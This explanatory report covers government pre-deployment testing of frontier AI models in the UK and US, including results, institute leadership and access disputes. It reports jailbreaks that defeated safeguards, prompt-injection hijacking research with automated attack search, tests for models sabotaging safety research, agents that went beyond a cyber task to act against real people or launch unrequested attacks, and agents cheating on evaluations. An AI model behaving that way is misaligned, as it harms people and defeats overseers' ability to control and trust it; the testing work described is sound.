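# Who leads pre-deployment testing at national AI safety and security institutes

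## What do government institutes test before a model is released, and what did the first joint tests find?

In pre-deployment testing, an outside body tests an AI model before the developer releases it. Since 2023, several governments have set up institutes to do this for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The United Kingdom founded its AI Safety Institute (UK AISI) in November 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The United States put its AI Safety Institute (US AISI), renamed in June 2025, inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement agency. Japan, Korea, Singapore and Canada also run institutes. British and American testers look mainly for abilities that could help someone do serious harm, such as breaking into computer systems or handling dangerous pathogens, and for weaknesses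 in developers' safeguards.

In 2024, an institute could test a model before release only if the developer voluntarily agreed to give it access. UK AISI had begun testing by February 2024, according to its *Updates on AISI's work*, and in April the UK and US institutes agreed to test models jointly and share access to them. On 29 August 2024, NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* announced separate memoranda of understanding with OpenAI and Anthropic. These gave US AISI a framework for access to major new models before and after release. In return, the institute planned to offer feedback on possible safety improvements. NIST did not announce any power to hold back a release, and *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (Jackson, 2024) described the memoranda as not legally binding.

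Because access is voluntary, developers also have some say over how deeply the institutes can test. UK AISI had tested an earlier version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024. A forum post from that month, *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, argued that the institute had probably received only shallow access, since Anthropic would otherwise have mentioned more. This is an inference from what Anthropic didn't say, but the worry behind it is reasonable, because users have far more time than testers and may later find abilities that the testers missed.

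### How a test runs

In late 2024, the UK and US institutes jointly tested two models, an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1, and described their procedure in detail. Each developer first gave them access to a pre-release version for what both reports call "a limited period", though neither gives the number of days. Staff ran trial versions of their tests on a small development set of tasks and read the results by hand, looking for faults in the set-up that might reduce the model's performance. They then corrected prompts and software, ran the full set, checked the results and wrote them up.

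The institutes gave their findings to the developers before release and published reports afterwards. The Sonnet report came out four weeks after launch (22 October to 19 November 2024), and the o1 report came out thirteen days after (5 to 18 December). UK AISI assessed biology in both exercises but published nothing on it. OpenAI's *o1 System Card* (2024) acknowledged the institutes' tests but left out their results.

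Many of the tasks test the model as an agent, a program that takes a series of steps towards a goal. The testers' software sends the model a description of the task and the available tools. The model proposes an action, and the software carries it out inside a sealed virtual computer and returns the output to the model. This repeats until the model submits a solution or reaches the step limit.

A model's score therefore depends partly on elicitation, the effort testers put into drawing out its full ability, for example by giving it tools or more attempts. In the Sonnet exercise, US AISI supplied Python software for handling DNA sequences, and the model's score on sequence questions rose significantly. Halving the step limit from 100 messages to 50 lowered Sonnet's success rate on cyber tasks by less than one percent, so US AISI thought a larger allowance might add little. That no longer holds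 for newer models. UK AISI's *More compute, more capability* (2026) showed that raising the cap on computing changes the ability the institute measures, and The Decoder reported a gain in success rates of up to 25 percent in *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents*.

Institutes test a model's safeguards separately from its capabilities, meaning what it can do. Safeguards are the training and filters a developer uses to make a model refuse harmful requests. Testers attack them with jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get round the refusal, to measure how hard it would be for someone with bad intentions to use the model's capabilities.

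### Who does what inside an institute

Three jobs at these institutes are easy to confuse. The head of an institute runs the organisation and speaks for it. For example, NIST quoted Elizabeth Kelly, as director of US AISI, on the August 2024 agreements. A senior scientist decides what the institute should test and which results would be worrying. The leader of a testing team builds the tasks, for instance in cybersecurity, and runs them on a particular model.

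Job titles don't reliably show which of these someone does. In April 2024 the U.S. Department of Commerce announced that Paul Christiano, as head of AI safety at US AISI, would design and conduct tests of frontier models. Irving, the chief scientist at UK AISI, wrote in *Why I joined AISI* (2024) that he spent most of his time on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe, and that advising on evaluations was one of his other tasks. UK AISI also had a chief technology officer, Jade Leung, whose appointment it announced in May 2024.

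Governments usually name the head of their institute but seldom its team leaders. The British and American governments have also named senior scientists. The two joint reports run to about eighty pages and credit the work to "staff" without naming any testers.

### The two joint tests of late 2024

MLex, in *US and UK AI Safety Institutes' first 'joint' test results* (2024), noted that the two institutes had never before shared results of parallel pre-deployment tests. The tests were "joint" in that each institute ran its own and the two then compared methods and interpretations. US AISI and UK AISI (2024) tested the upgraded Sonnet in four domains: biology, cyber, software and AI development, and safeguards. Their o1 report (2024) covered all of these except safeguards. The institutes compared each model with reference models on the market to see how much a new release would add to what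 anyone could already use.

| Task set | Upgraded Sonnet | Best reference model | o1 | Best reference model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench: 40 public cyber challenges (US) | 32.5% | 35% | 45% | 35% |
| Cyber tasks at "technical non-expert" level (UK) | 90% | 82% | 79% | 90% |
| Cyber tasks at "apprentice" level (UK) | 36% | 29% | 36% | 46% |
| MLAgentBench: improving machine-learning models (US) | 57% | 48% | 48% | 49% |
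| Software engineering (UK) | 66% | 64% | 50% | 67% |
| General reasoning (UK) | 47% | 35% | 57% | 58% |

The cyber figures are the share of tasks a model solved at least once in ten attempts. On MLAgentBench, 0% is the unimproved starting point and 100% is the best human result. These results are now dated. o1 ranked first of 86 tracked models at its release and has since dropped to 124th of 248, according to Epoch AI's *o1*. UK AISI first saw models complete expert-level cyber tasks in 2025.

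The upgraded Sonnet's apprentice-level score of 36%, against 29% for its predecessor, is a lead of one task. UK AISI had 14 tasks at this level, which stands for one to three years of professional experience, and the scores correspond to five and four tasks solved. The tasks are capture-the-flag challenges, in which the model must break through a chain of defences to find a hidden string of text.

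The institutes measured uncertainty by dividing the standard deviation of the task scores by the square root of the number of tasks. For five successes in 14 tasks, that gives √(0.357 × 0.643) ÷ √14, or about 0.13 (13 percentage points). This is nearly twice the gap between the model and the previous Sonnet, so the result is hardly evidence of progress over that model. It is decent evidence that the model could solve some apprentice-level puzzles, given tools and ten tries, and that it was ahead of OpenAI's older GPT-4o, which solved none. It does not mean that 36% of real attacks would succeed, because UK AISI did not guarantee that its tasks resembled the work of real attackers.

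The o1 exercise happened to provide a check on this, because the institutes used the same version of the upgraded Sonnet as a reference model. Its apprentice-level score rose to 46%, or six tasks out of 13. Its MLAgentBench score fell from 57% to 49% after US AISI had doubled the number of attempts and changed the time limits. So changes in the test, plus chance, moved one model's scores by about as much as many of the differences between models in the table.

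UK AISI also had experts step in where Sonnet had failed, to find out how much human help it needed. In one task, Sonnet reliably found two of three security flaws but could not exploit the hardest one even with hints. In another, the expert gave it the right strategy and a skeleton of the code, and it still failed to write a working attack. These probes covered only a few tasks, but they are more direct evidence than a success rate of whether the model would help someone who already knows part of the answer.

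For biology, US AISI used five of the eight question sets in LAB-Bench, a public collection of multiple-choice questions about practical laboratory research. Sonnet did clearly worse than human experts on cloning procedures, lab protocols and scientific figures, about as well on tables, and slightly better on DNA and protein sequences when it had software tools. US AISI did not test knowledge of biological weapons, and it suggested that trials with people in a real laboratory would better measure how much an AI model helps.

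The safeguard results are the clearest in either report because the effects are so large. UK AISI tested the new Sonnet with an unchanged attack it had written for the previous one. On a public set of harmful requests, the model complied 78% of the time on the first attempt and with 98% of the requests within five attempts. A simple template raised compliance on harmful agent tasks from 13% to 84%. US AISI graded answers from 1 to 5 for helpfulness. Without an attack, 98% of answers got the lowest grade, but under each of four attacks, at least half got a 4 or a 5.

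UK AISI concluded that the safeguards would not reliably stop a determined person, and both institutes added that earlier research had found the same of other public models. One weakness in the grading is that most of UK AISI's tests scored whether the model complied, not whether the harmful answer was correct, although the main attack barely reduced the model's accuracy on a hard science quiz. The institutes also noted that a developer can prevent misuse by means outside the model, which they had not examined.

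### What the o1 test added

NIST's summary, *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*, reports that o1 performed largely on par with the reference models except on Cybench, where it solved 18 of the 40 challenges and the best reference model solved 14. o1 solved every challenge that any reference model had solved, plus three more, all in cryptography. Specialists from the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency helped US AISI with the cyber testing by reading transcripts and judging how realistic the challenges were.

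The apprentice-level figure for o1 needs some caution because the report by US AISI and UK AISI gives it as 46% in the list of findings and 36% in the body. NIST used 36%, but no whole number of successes out of 13 tasks gives that figure, since four would be 31% and five would be 38%.

In biology, the testing method also affected how the models compared with human experts. US AISI tried a new format, rewriting some of the multiple-choice questions so that the models had to supply the answer themselves. Most scores fell, presumably because the models had got some of the original questions right by ruling out wrong options. On cloning questions, o1's score rose to match human experts when US AISI took its most frequent answer over 20 tries.

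The version of o1 that OpenAI supplied had trouble calling tools and formatting its output. The testers adjusted their software to help it recover from errors, and warned that a version better tuned for tools might score higher. On a set of tasks with deliberately faulty tools, o1 succeeded 24% of the time and its predecessor, o1-preview, 73%. The institutes did not attribute that gap to the formatting trouble, but it may have contributed, since a stronger model would be unlikely to fall so far behind on ability alone. The tested version also lacked some of the protections OpenAI planned for the public release.

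In both reports, the institutes called their findings preliminary and told readers not to take them as a sign that a model was "safe or appropriate for release". They had spent far less on each task than a human worker would have cost, and they expected users to discover techniques that the institutes had not had time to try. Most of the UK cyber tasks were at apprentice level or below, a few were harder, and none reached the level of a state attacker. For o1, UK AISI also said that it could not assess the upper limit of the model's cyber capabilities in the time it had.

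## Who has led model testing at the UK institute since 2023?

As of early December 2026, Henry de Zoete is the director of UK AISI and Nate Burnikell is its chief strategy officer. Both took up their posts in August. On 29 November they wrote to the prime minister as the institute's directors, in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026). UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* reported that de Zoete had long advised the government on AI, technology and investment, and had helped set up the institute. He also founded the company Look After My Bills.

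The director may share the top job with a chief research officer. UK AISI's *Chief Research Officer*, a job advertisement from June 2026, offered £230,000 to £240,000 a year for someone to lead the institute alongside the director. This person would set the institute's technical vision and decide which areas its scientists focus on, so the post is close to head of testing. It is unclear whether anyone holds it. Only de Zoete and Burnikell signed the November letter, and a chief research officer would probably have signed it too. In October the institute was still inviting interest from possible research directors, according to UK AISI's *Current openings at AI Security Institute*.

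If the post is empty, the gap is serious, because the institute's chief scientist and chief technology officer both stepped down in 2026. Burnikell has set research strategy, but neither he nor de Zoete appears to have worked as a researcher.

### From taskforce to institute

The institute grew out of a taskforce that Ian Hogarth, a technology investor and entrepreneur, chaired in 2023. The government first called it the Foundation Model Taskforce, then renamed it the Frontier AI Taskforce, and turned it into the institute at the Bletchley Park summit that November. Yarin Gal, an Oxford professor, was among its first research hires. By November 2026, UK AISI's *Careers* page listed him as a former research director.

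Burnikell was the taskforce's head of safety. His official biography, *Nate Burnikell*, describes a civil service career that included the government's COVID-19 taskforce and the team behind the Homes for Ukraine scheme. He has held leadership posts at the institute since it opened, most recently as deputy director of the research unit, where he led the technical research and evaluation teams. Of the institute's current leaders, he has the best-documented claim to have run its testing.

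UK AISI says in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* that it has evaluated frontier systems since November 2023, the month of the summit. The institute was only weeks old then, so most of the people who ran those first tests had presumably come from the taskforce.

### Directors and scientists

| Name | Post | In post | Came from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ian Hogarth | Chair | From 2023; still chair in June 2026 | Technology investment |
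| Oliver Ilott | Founding director | November 2023 to August 2025 | Prime minister's private office |
| Adam Beaumont | Interim director | Autumn 2025 to August 2026 | GCHQ |
| Henry de Zoete | Director | Since August 2026 | Advising government; start-ups |
| Nate Burnikell | Head of safety, later deputy director for research, now chief strategy officer | Since 2023 | Civil service |
| Yarin Gal | Research director | From 2023; had left by November 2026 | University of Oxford |
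| Jade Leung | Chief technology officer, now vice-chair | 2023 to September 2026 | OpenAI |
| Geoffrey Irving | Research director, then chief scientist | April 2024 to 2026 | Google DeepMind, earlier OpenAI |
| Chris Summerfield | Research director | In post in June 2026 | University of Oxford |

The people who run the institute have mostly come from inside government, while its senior scientists have mostly come from AI companies and universities. Ilott, who was director during the joint tests of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, is typical of the first group. According to his official biography, *Ollie Ilott*, he led the domestic affairs team in the prime minister's private office, and before that he worked on Brexit and on strategy for the COVID-19 taskforce.

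Ilott left the post after about 21 months but stayed involved with the institute. In August 2025 he became interim director general for AI at the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), with UK AISI among his responsibilities. In June 2026 he was holding the information session for prospective applicants for chief research officer. It is unclear whether the institute still belongs to DSIT. UKTN called the department "now scrapped", but the institute's website still listed it as the parent department in December.

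Beaumont had been chief AI officer at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. His official biography, *Adam Beaumont*, says he also led an AI research lab and handled crises during major terrorist incidents. Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director* treated the appointment as a sign that the institute would keep its focus on national security and work more closely with the intelligence agencies. He returned to GCHQ after less than a year in the role.

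The tests also changed during Beaumont's time. The 2024 exercises mainly measured what a model could do. In 2026, UK AISI tested how pre-release versions of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.7 would behave, particularly whether they would sabotage AI safety research they were supposed to help with. Developers now use their own models for such research, and the concern is that a model that quietly did it badly could make later models less safe.

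Leung served longest of the scientists. Markson's *PM picks former OpenAI exec as new AI adviser* (2025) reports that she led governance work at OpenAI before leaving for the new institute in 2023. From August 2025 she also advised the prime minister on AI, so she was a part-time chief technology officer for her last year in the post. She stepped back from both jobs at the end of September 2026 for personal reasons. The Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) credits her with helping to build the institute's technical research. The announcement promised a new adviser for the prime minister but did not mention a new chief technology officer.

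Irving accepted his post in December 2023 and started in April 2024. In May 2026 he announced that he would move back to California for family reasons and start a non-profit for alignment research, the study of how to make AI systems reliably do what people intend. He planned to keep advising the institute. Summerfield was research director in June 2026. At that time, UK AISI's *About* page listed a budget of £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff.

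Very few of those hundred are publicly known as leaders of a testing team. UK AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), published on 1 December, credits the Cyber and Autonomous Systems team and no individuals. The institute's job listings mention other teams for chemistry and biology, alignment, human influence, and attacking safeguards (the "red team"), but don't name their leaders. There may be good security reasons for this, but it means an outsider can't judge the experience of the person who designed a particular test.

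### What the institute's leaders think testing can show

Irving's *Reflections on AISI* is the fullest account by any of these people. When he arrived, he spent roughly 80% of his advising time on safety cases. By the end, he spent only about 20% on one subject, alignment, and the rest advising most of the institute's research teams.

The institute set up a safety case team soon after Irving joined, and later split it into several teams. He says it did so because different risks allow different kinds of oversight. For biological misuse, developers broadly agree on what the threat looks like and have real safeguards in place, so testers can attack those safeguards to see whether they work.

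Loss of control, in which an AI system acts against the wishes of the people running it, is harder to test. Experts disagree about how plausible it is and what form it would take. When the institute began work on it, no developer had defences to attack, so one team of researchers simulated some and another tried to beat them. OpenAI and Anthropic have since deployed monitors of this kind. Irving counts this as progress and calls alignment "subtler still".

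This helps show how far to rely on a result. If testers get past a safeguard that a company actually uses, they have learned something definite about a real product. If a simulated defence fails, the lesson depends on how closely the simulation resembles what a company would build, and for some risks nobody yet knows how close it is. Testing therefore gives firmer answers about dangers that already exist than about those that could turn out to be worst.

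Irving also changed his mind about what outsiders can contribute. He had left Google DeepMind thinking he was giving up safety research to advise on policy, because the best research needed a developer's access and scale. He now calls that "a bad take". He says some work does go most smoothly inside a company, such as work that needs full-scale training or complete access to the internals of the most capable models. But he thinks companies' safety teams have settled on a narrow set of strategies, partly through groupthink, and that independent groups could try others. Irving was also trying to recruit his successor in this piece, so his praise for the institute is weaker evidence than his concession about access, which doesn't help his pitch.

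Beaumont was more general, saying in a statement to Transformer that the government had to "resist false certainty" about the future of AI and build up evidence that would let it act proportionately. The institute attaches specific cautions to its results. For its December paper, it built Zero Energy, a simulated company network that security specialists had reviewed and that had no deliberately planted way in. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra both solved it, a much harder task than the apprentice-level puzzles that made up much of the 2024 tests. However, the testers had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, and they said the results do not reflect how the models perform with safeguards on, as they would be for the public.

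Outsiders can check only part of this work. UK AISI says it cannot publish its methods in full because they are sensitive.

In their letter of 29 November, De Zoete and Burnikell went beyond any test result. They told Burnham that AI companies were using AI to build their next models and that there was evidence of this speeding up development. They believed that AI "could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control" it, and that serious harm might follow. Burnham read two passages from the letter to a committee of MPs on 30 November, and Byrne published the transcript in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026).

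They described themselves as "highly uncertain" about this and about whether AI could ever build better AI with no human involved. The warning is a forecast, and no evaluation of a single model could confirm it. The institute's measurements give it some support, since its trends report found performance in some areas doubling every eight months. But the forecast depends just as much on how fast oversight will improve over the same period, which those measurements cannot show.

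### The pause of August 2026

In August 2026 UK AISI reported that AI agents in one of its cyber tests had gone beyond their task and acted against real people. It paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations and tightened its security, with support from the National Cyber Security Centre. At the start of October it announced in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that it could resume most of its evaluation work.

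The institute still managed to test GPT-6 Astra before OpenAI released it in early September. In the tests, described in UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026), other AI models simulated the whole setting, so nothing Astra did could reach a real system. The testers turned off the filters that normally block attacks to see what the model would attempt by itself. Astra carried out attacks nobody had asked for, and did so more often than GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5.

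Simulation makes such a test safe, but it also makes the results harder to interpret because a model might behave differently if it thinks the scenario is fictional. The institute's researchers had this problem with the August incident. They were unsure how far the agent had believed the scenario was made up, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026).

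### Access to American models

The most capable models come from American companies, and UK AISI's access to them is voluntary. That access proved fragile in September 2026, when Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 without submitting it to the institute. This had never happened before with an Anthropic model, as Jones reported in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (2026). Anthropic designed the model for cybersecurity and the life sciences and had limited it to a set of American organisations. The company said it was working with the US government to widen access as quickly as possible.

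Ticong, in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (2026), described the pre-release access the institute had lost. A year earlier, Anthropic had described giving government researchers versions of its systems at several stages of development, along with early safeguards to attack and internal security information. Their findings had led it to change its defences. Testers can still find faults after a release, but too late for the developer to fix them before anyone uses the model.

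Mythos 5.1 shares its underlying model with Claude Fable 5.1, which was generally available, so the institute could presumably have studied Fable as any customer could. But Fable blocks much of the sensitive work that Mythos allows, which is the work the institute most needs to examine.

The reason for the change became clearer on 24 September, when Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with UK AISI until the US government had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, and a British official confirmed the report the next day, according to Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*. A senior American official said the aim was to make sure US systems were secure before partners got the models. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*,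 linked the request to Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which the companies had launched on 22 September.

The White House had asked only to review a model first, but if an American review lasts until launch day, the British testers get no time with the model before release.

The official also said that this had been US policy "with every new frontier model". That is hard to reconcile with UK AISI's recent tests of two models. It had tested Mythos 5, the predecessor of Mythos 5.1, even though the US government had restricted that model too. It had also tested GPT-6 Astra before launch, weeks before the request became public. American testers may have seen both models first, or officials may have applied the policy unevenly. De Zoete acknowledged publicly that the institute had not had access to Mythos 5.1, and he had no way to require it.

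On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had reversed the request and that American developers could again give the institute early access. The Reuters account, published in the Straits Times as *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), said that neither company nor the president's representatives had responded to requests for comment. The Telegraph is therefore the only source for the reversal, though later events are consistent with its report. In late November the institute was still promising recruits pre-release access to several frontier models. Its December tests of GPT-6.2 Astra, with safeguards off, would have been difficult without OpenAI's help, although it is unclear from the paper's summary whether they began before the model's release in November.

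When Burnham read out the letter on 30 November, he proposed four principles for governing AI. One was that independent experts should be able to check how developers manage risks, possibly from inside the companies. He presented the principles as the start of an international conversation that Britain would lead during its G20 presidency in 2027. He did not announce a law that would require any developer to hand over a model.

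## Who has led model testing at the US institute under its three names?

The US institute has no permanent director. Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, has also been its acting director since July 2026. He still held both posts on 8 November, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, and the government does not appear to have appointed anyone since. NIST (2026) announced in July that Raman had been confirmed as its director. He was previously dean of engineering at Purdue University.

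Raman holds the title, but others seem to have much of the authority over testing. Some of the institute's senior officials reportedly answer to the White House. A June 2026 executive order also made the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) the final judge of which models are capable enough at hacking to need a government review.

### The people in charge

| Name | Post | In post | Came from |
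|---|---|---|---|
| Elizabeth Kelly | Director | February 2024 to February 2025 | Biden White House |
| Paul Christiano | Head of AI safety | From April 2024; leaving date unclear | OpenAI; Alignment Research Center |
| Andrew Kane | Chief of staff | In post in March 2026 | Unclear |
| Collin Burns | Chosen as director, then dropped | April 2026, for a few days | Anthropic, earlier OpenAI |
| Chris Fall | Director | April to July 2026 | Energy Department; MITRE |
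| Arvind Raman | Acting director | Since July 2026 | Purdue University |

Kelly, a former economic adviser in President Biden's White House, was director during the August 2024 agreements and the joint tests of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1. Christiano, the scientist of the pair, was a former OpenAI researcher who had founded the non-profit Alignment Research Center. Under Kelly, the institute also wrote guidance for developers. SIIA's *Request for Comment on NIST 800-1* (2024), a trade association's letter to her, responded to a draft on managing the risk that people misuse powerful models.

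It is unclear who ran the institute for the fourteen months after Kelly left. Slides dated 10 June 2025 (NIST, 2025) list Craig Burkhardt as acting director of NIST, which put him above the institute, but list no director for the institute itself. In March 2026, a NIST presentation to its advisory committee (NIST, 2026) introduced the institute through Kane, the institute's chief of staff, but did not name a director, a successor to Christiano or the leader of any testing team. Testing continued throughout this period, but these documents don't show who led it.

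In April 2026 the Commerce Department, NIST's parent, chose Burns as director and dropped him within days. Accounts differ on how far his appointment had progressed. Mitchell (2026) reported in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* that the department selected Fall while Burns was still completing the formalities of joining. The trade news site MeriTalk cited a Washington Post report that officials had asked Burns to resign after the White House realised he had worked for Anthropic. The Associated Press later described him as hired and then fired.

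The administration was in a legal fight with Anthropic at the time. The company had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the secretary of war had declared it a risk to the military's supply chain.

People can fairly object to putting someone straight from a developer in charge of testing that developer's models. But the UK institute has people who know how such models work partly because it has recruited senior scientists from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The reported objection to Burns also concerned one company that was in dispute with the government, rather than conflicts of interest in general. None of the other known directors had been a researcher at an AI company.

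Fall directed the Energy Department's Office of Science in the first Trump administration, and had previously held senior posts at the Office of Naval Research and the White House science office. He then spent three or four years as a vice-president of MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the government. Bennet (2026) reports in *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* that he was advising the deputy secretary of commerce just before his appointment.

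The department confirmed Fall's resignation on 20 July, three months after he started. According to Axios' *Scoop*, a Commerce official said that the appointment had always been temporary and that Raman had been reviewing candidates for several weeks. In its April statement, however, the department had called Fall "the next Director" and had not described the post as temporary. Raman took office at NIST only on 30 June, so he must have begun looking for a replacement almost as soon as he arrived. That suggests the department had decided to replace Fall before he resigned, but not that it had planned to from the start. The department expected to name a new director "in the coming weeks". More than four months later, Raman still appears to be filling in.

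### What changed with the names

The Commerce Department created US AISI in November 2023 at Biden's direction. In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (US CAISI) and promised that innovators would "no longer be limited by these standards". It stayed inside NIST, whose slides from that month describe it as industry's main point of contact in the government for testing and joint research.

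The latest name came after President Trump adopted "super intelligence" as his preferred term for artificial intelligence. NIST had put the term on its main AI page, *Super intelligence* (2017), by 30 September 2026. By 12 October, news reports were calling the institute the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

The institute's stated aims changed more than its tests did. In the March 2026 presentation, the aims included spreading American AI through the economy, encouraging its adoption abroad and tracking competition with China. But the institute still tested models for dangerous abilities in cybersecurity, chemistry and biology, and for general skill at software engineering, reasoning and mathematics. It also chaired a taskforce called TRAINS (Testing Risks of AI for National Security), which brought in experts from the NSA, the National Institutes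 of Health and the departments of energy, homeland security and war.

Its memoranda with AI companies also waived the companies' terms of service, which would normally forbid the attacks testers use to probe a model's safeguards. The institute shared its results with the companies in confidence. It had a memorandum with UK AISI too.

On 5 May 2026 the institute announced further agreements to test models before release, with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to AI Law Wiki (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic already had agreements, so the total rose to five American developers. Fall had been director for less than two weeks, so his predecessors had presumably done most of the negotiating.

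### Tests of Chinese models and of AI agents

In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, the administration told the institute to study leading Chinese models and, where appropriate, publish evaluations of how closely they follow Chinese Communist Party talking points. The institute called this work "rapid-fire evaluation". By March 2026 it had produced a general report on models from the Chinese company DeepSeek and another on how those models advance party narratives.

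This differs from pre-deployment testing. Anyone can download DeepSeek's models, so testers need no agreement with the company, but they can start only after the models are released.

Much of the institute's technical work has been on hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in something an AI agent will read, such as an email, and the agent follows them instead of its user's. To test for this, the institute built an imitation of Google's office software and used language models to fill it with thousands of realistic files. It published its first results in January 2025, shortly before Kelly left.

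The institute then built a system to find attacks automatically using evolutionary search, which generally means trying a batch of attacks, keeping those that come closest to working, altering or combining them, and trying again. It measured how much of this effort was needed to break each model.

That is more informative than testing against a fixed list of attacks. A developer can train a model to resist known attacks, and the model may then do well on the list but still be vulnerable to someone who adapts. NIST warns in its presentation that security benchmarks often overestimate how well models withstand attackers who adjust their methods.

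The presentation also reports that Chinese models were much more vulnerable to hijacking than American ones. This may well be true, and search effort is harder to slant than a reviewer's opinion. But the institute is supposed to promote American AI, so it has a stake in the comparison, and it chooses which models to include and when to publish. Its work with American companies is also confidential, so outsiders are likely to learn more about the faults of a DeepSeek model than about those of an American model that the institute has examined much more closely.

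In NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which sought comments on draft guidance until March 2026, the institute said that consistent practices for valid and reproducible testing were "only beginning to emerge". It has also published research on agents that cheat on evaluations. Cheating can make a model look more capable than it is, so a high score is hard to interpret until someone has checked how the model got it.

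These documents are more useful on the limits of testing than the Commerce Department's statement on Fall's appointment. The department wrote about ensuring that America "leads the world in evaluating frontier AI models" but did not discuss what an evaluation can establish.

### The halt to public reports

In June 2026, Trump administration officials told the institute to stop publishing reports on the models it reviewed. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, citing the Wall Street Journal, described this as a pause while the government carried out the president's new executive order on AI. The article also described a fight inside the White House over who should review the most powerful models and how much the public should see.

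Members of Congress began asking about the halt in August, and the Associated Press found it still in force in November. The White House had already finished the testing framework that the order required, so if the pause was only meant to last until then, it should have ended in August. Officials may take "implementation" to mean something longer, but they don't seem to have given an end date.

The institute still publishes advice on how to test models, but its findings about particular models stay private. On 24 November it asked for comments on new draft guidance, in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). Uplift is how much AI improves what a person can do, compared with the same person working without it. The institute had already recommended uplift trials for biology in 2024.

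### The unpublished framework

The executive order, signed on 2 June 2026, gave officials until 1 August to set up a voluntary framework for testing advanced models before release. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the tests as assessments of how well a model can carry out cyberattacks, so the institute's work on chemistry and biology seems to fall outside the framework.

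The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) explains how the order divides the work. National security agencies build classified cyber tests and set a threshold. If the NSA director decides a model meets the threshold, it becomes a "covered frontier model". The government then asks the developer for access for up to 30 days before the model goes to "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure, which get it ahead of everyone else.

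Thirty days would be more definite than the "limited period" allowed for the 2024 tests. But the order also reduces the institute's standing in cyber testing. In March the institute chaired a taskforce that included the NSA, but by June the NSA's director had the final decision. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) says only that the institute "plays a role" in the framework.

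The White House announced on 3 August that it had met the deadline. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reported that the White House would not say what the framework contained or when companies would start using it. Officials went through the framework with companies the next day. Forlini's *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026) named OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft among them.

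Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that only participating companies would get the details of the White House framework for testing AI models, leaving researchers and American allies to guess at them. The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, when CBS News published *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

There are good reasons for some of this secrecy. If the test tasks leaked, developers could train models on them, making the scores less meaningful, and a detailed list of hacking tasks might help attackers. UK AISI also withholds sensitive parts of its methods. But the Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, complained that under the American framework the public would not learn the criteria, which companies were taking part or who the trusted partners were. Publishing the rules for choosing trusted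 partners probably would not help anyone cheat on a test.

Secrecy could also distort competition. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, reported that critics feared the government was quietly deciding who would get a head start. Smaller developers also have a practical problem. According to Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework*, a company left out of the briefings might have to decide whether to volunteer for tests it knew little about. Semafor also expected the framework to resemble the evaluations already under way, which would give companies with existing agreements an advantage.

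The Federation of American Scientists worries instead that mistakes will go uncaught, because the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides whether a model meets it, and no outside experts are in a position to catch an error. It proposes that government-funded research centres, including one run by MITRE, check the standards, and accepts that this would take extra time and money.

These centres don't depend on developers for funding, which is an advantage over many private testers. But they depend on government contracts and already work with the agencies they would be checking. They might be good at finding technical errors but less willing to challenge a decision their main customer had already made.

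### Who the testers answer to

Reuters, citing The Information, reported on 12 October 2026 that the administration planned to move three senior officials from the institute to the White House. The three, whose names are not public, would report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Cairncross's office had asked American companies in September to withhold new models from UK AISI until the US had tested them.

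A White House official attributed the move to poor coordination with the Commerce Department, while a Commerce official said that Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross six months earlier to help manage the institute. That would have been in about April, when the department dropped Burns and appointed Fall. If the Commerce official is right, Fall may never have had full control of the institute he was directing.

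In November, the Associated Press reported a smaller change. Two former officials told it that the institute's staff had recently been asked to report "informally" to a White House office. It's unclear whether the three officials have moved. Both accounts rest on anonymous sources, but both describe authority over the institute shifting towards the White House.

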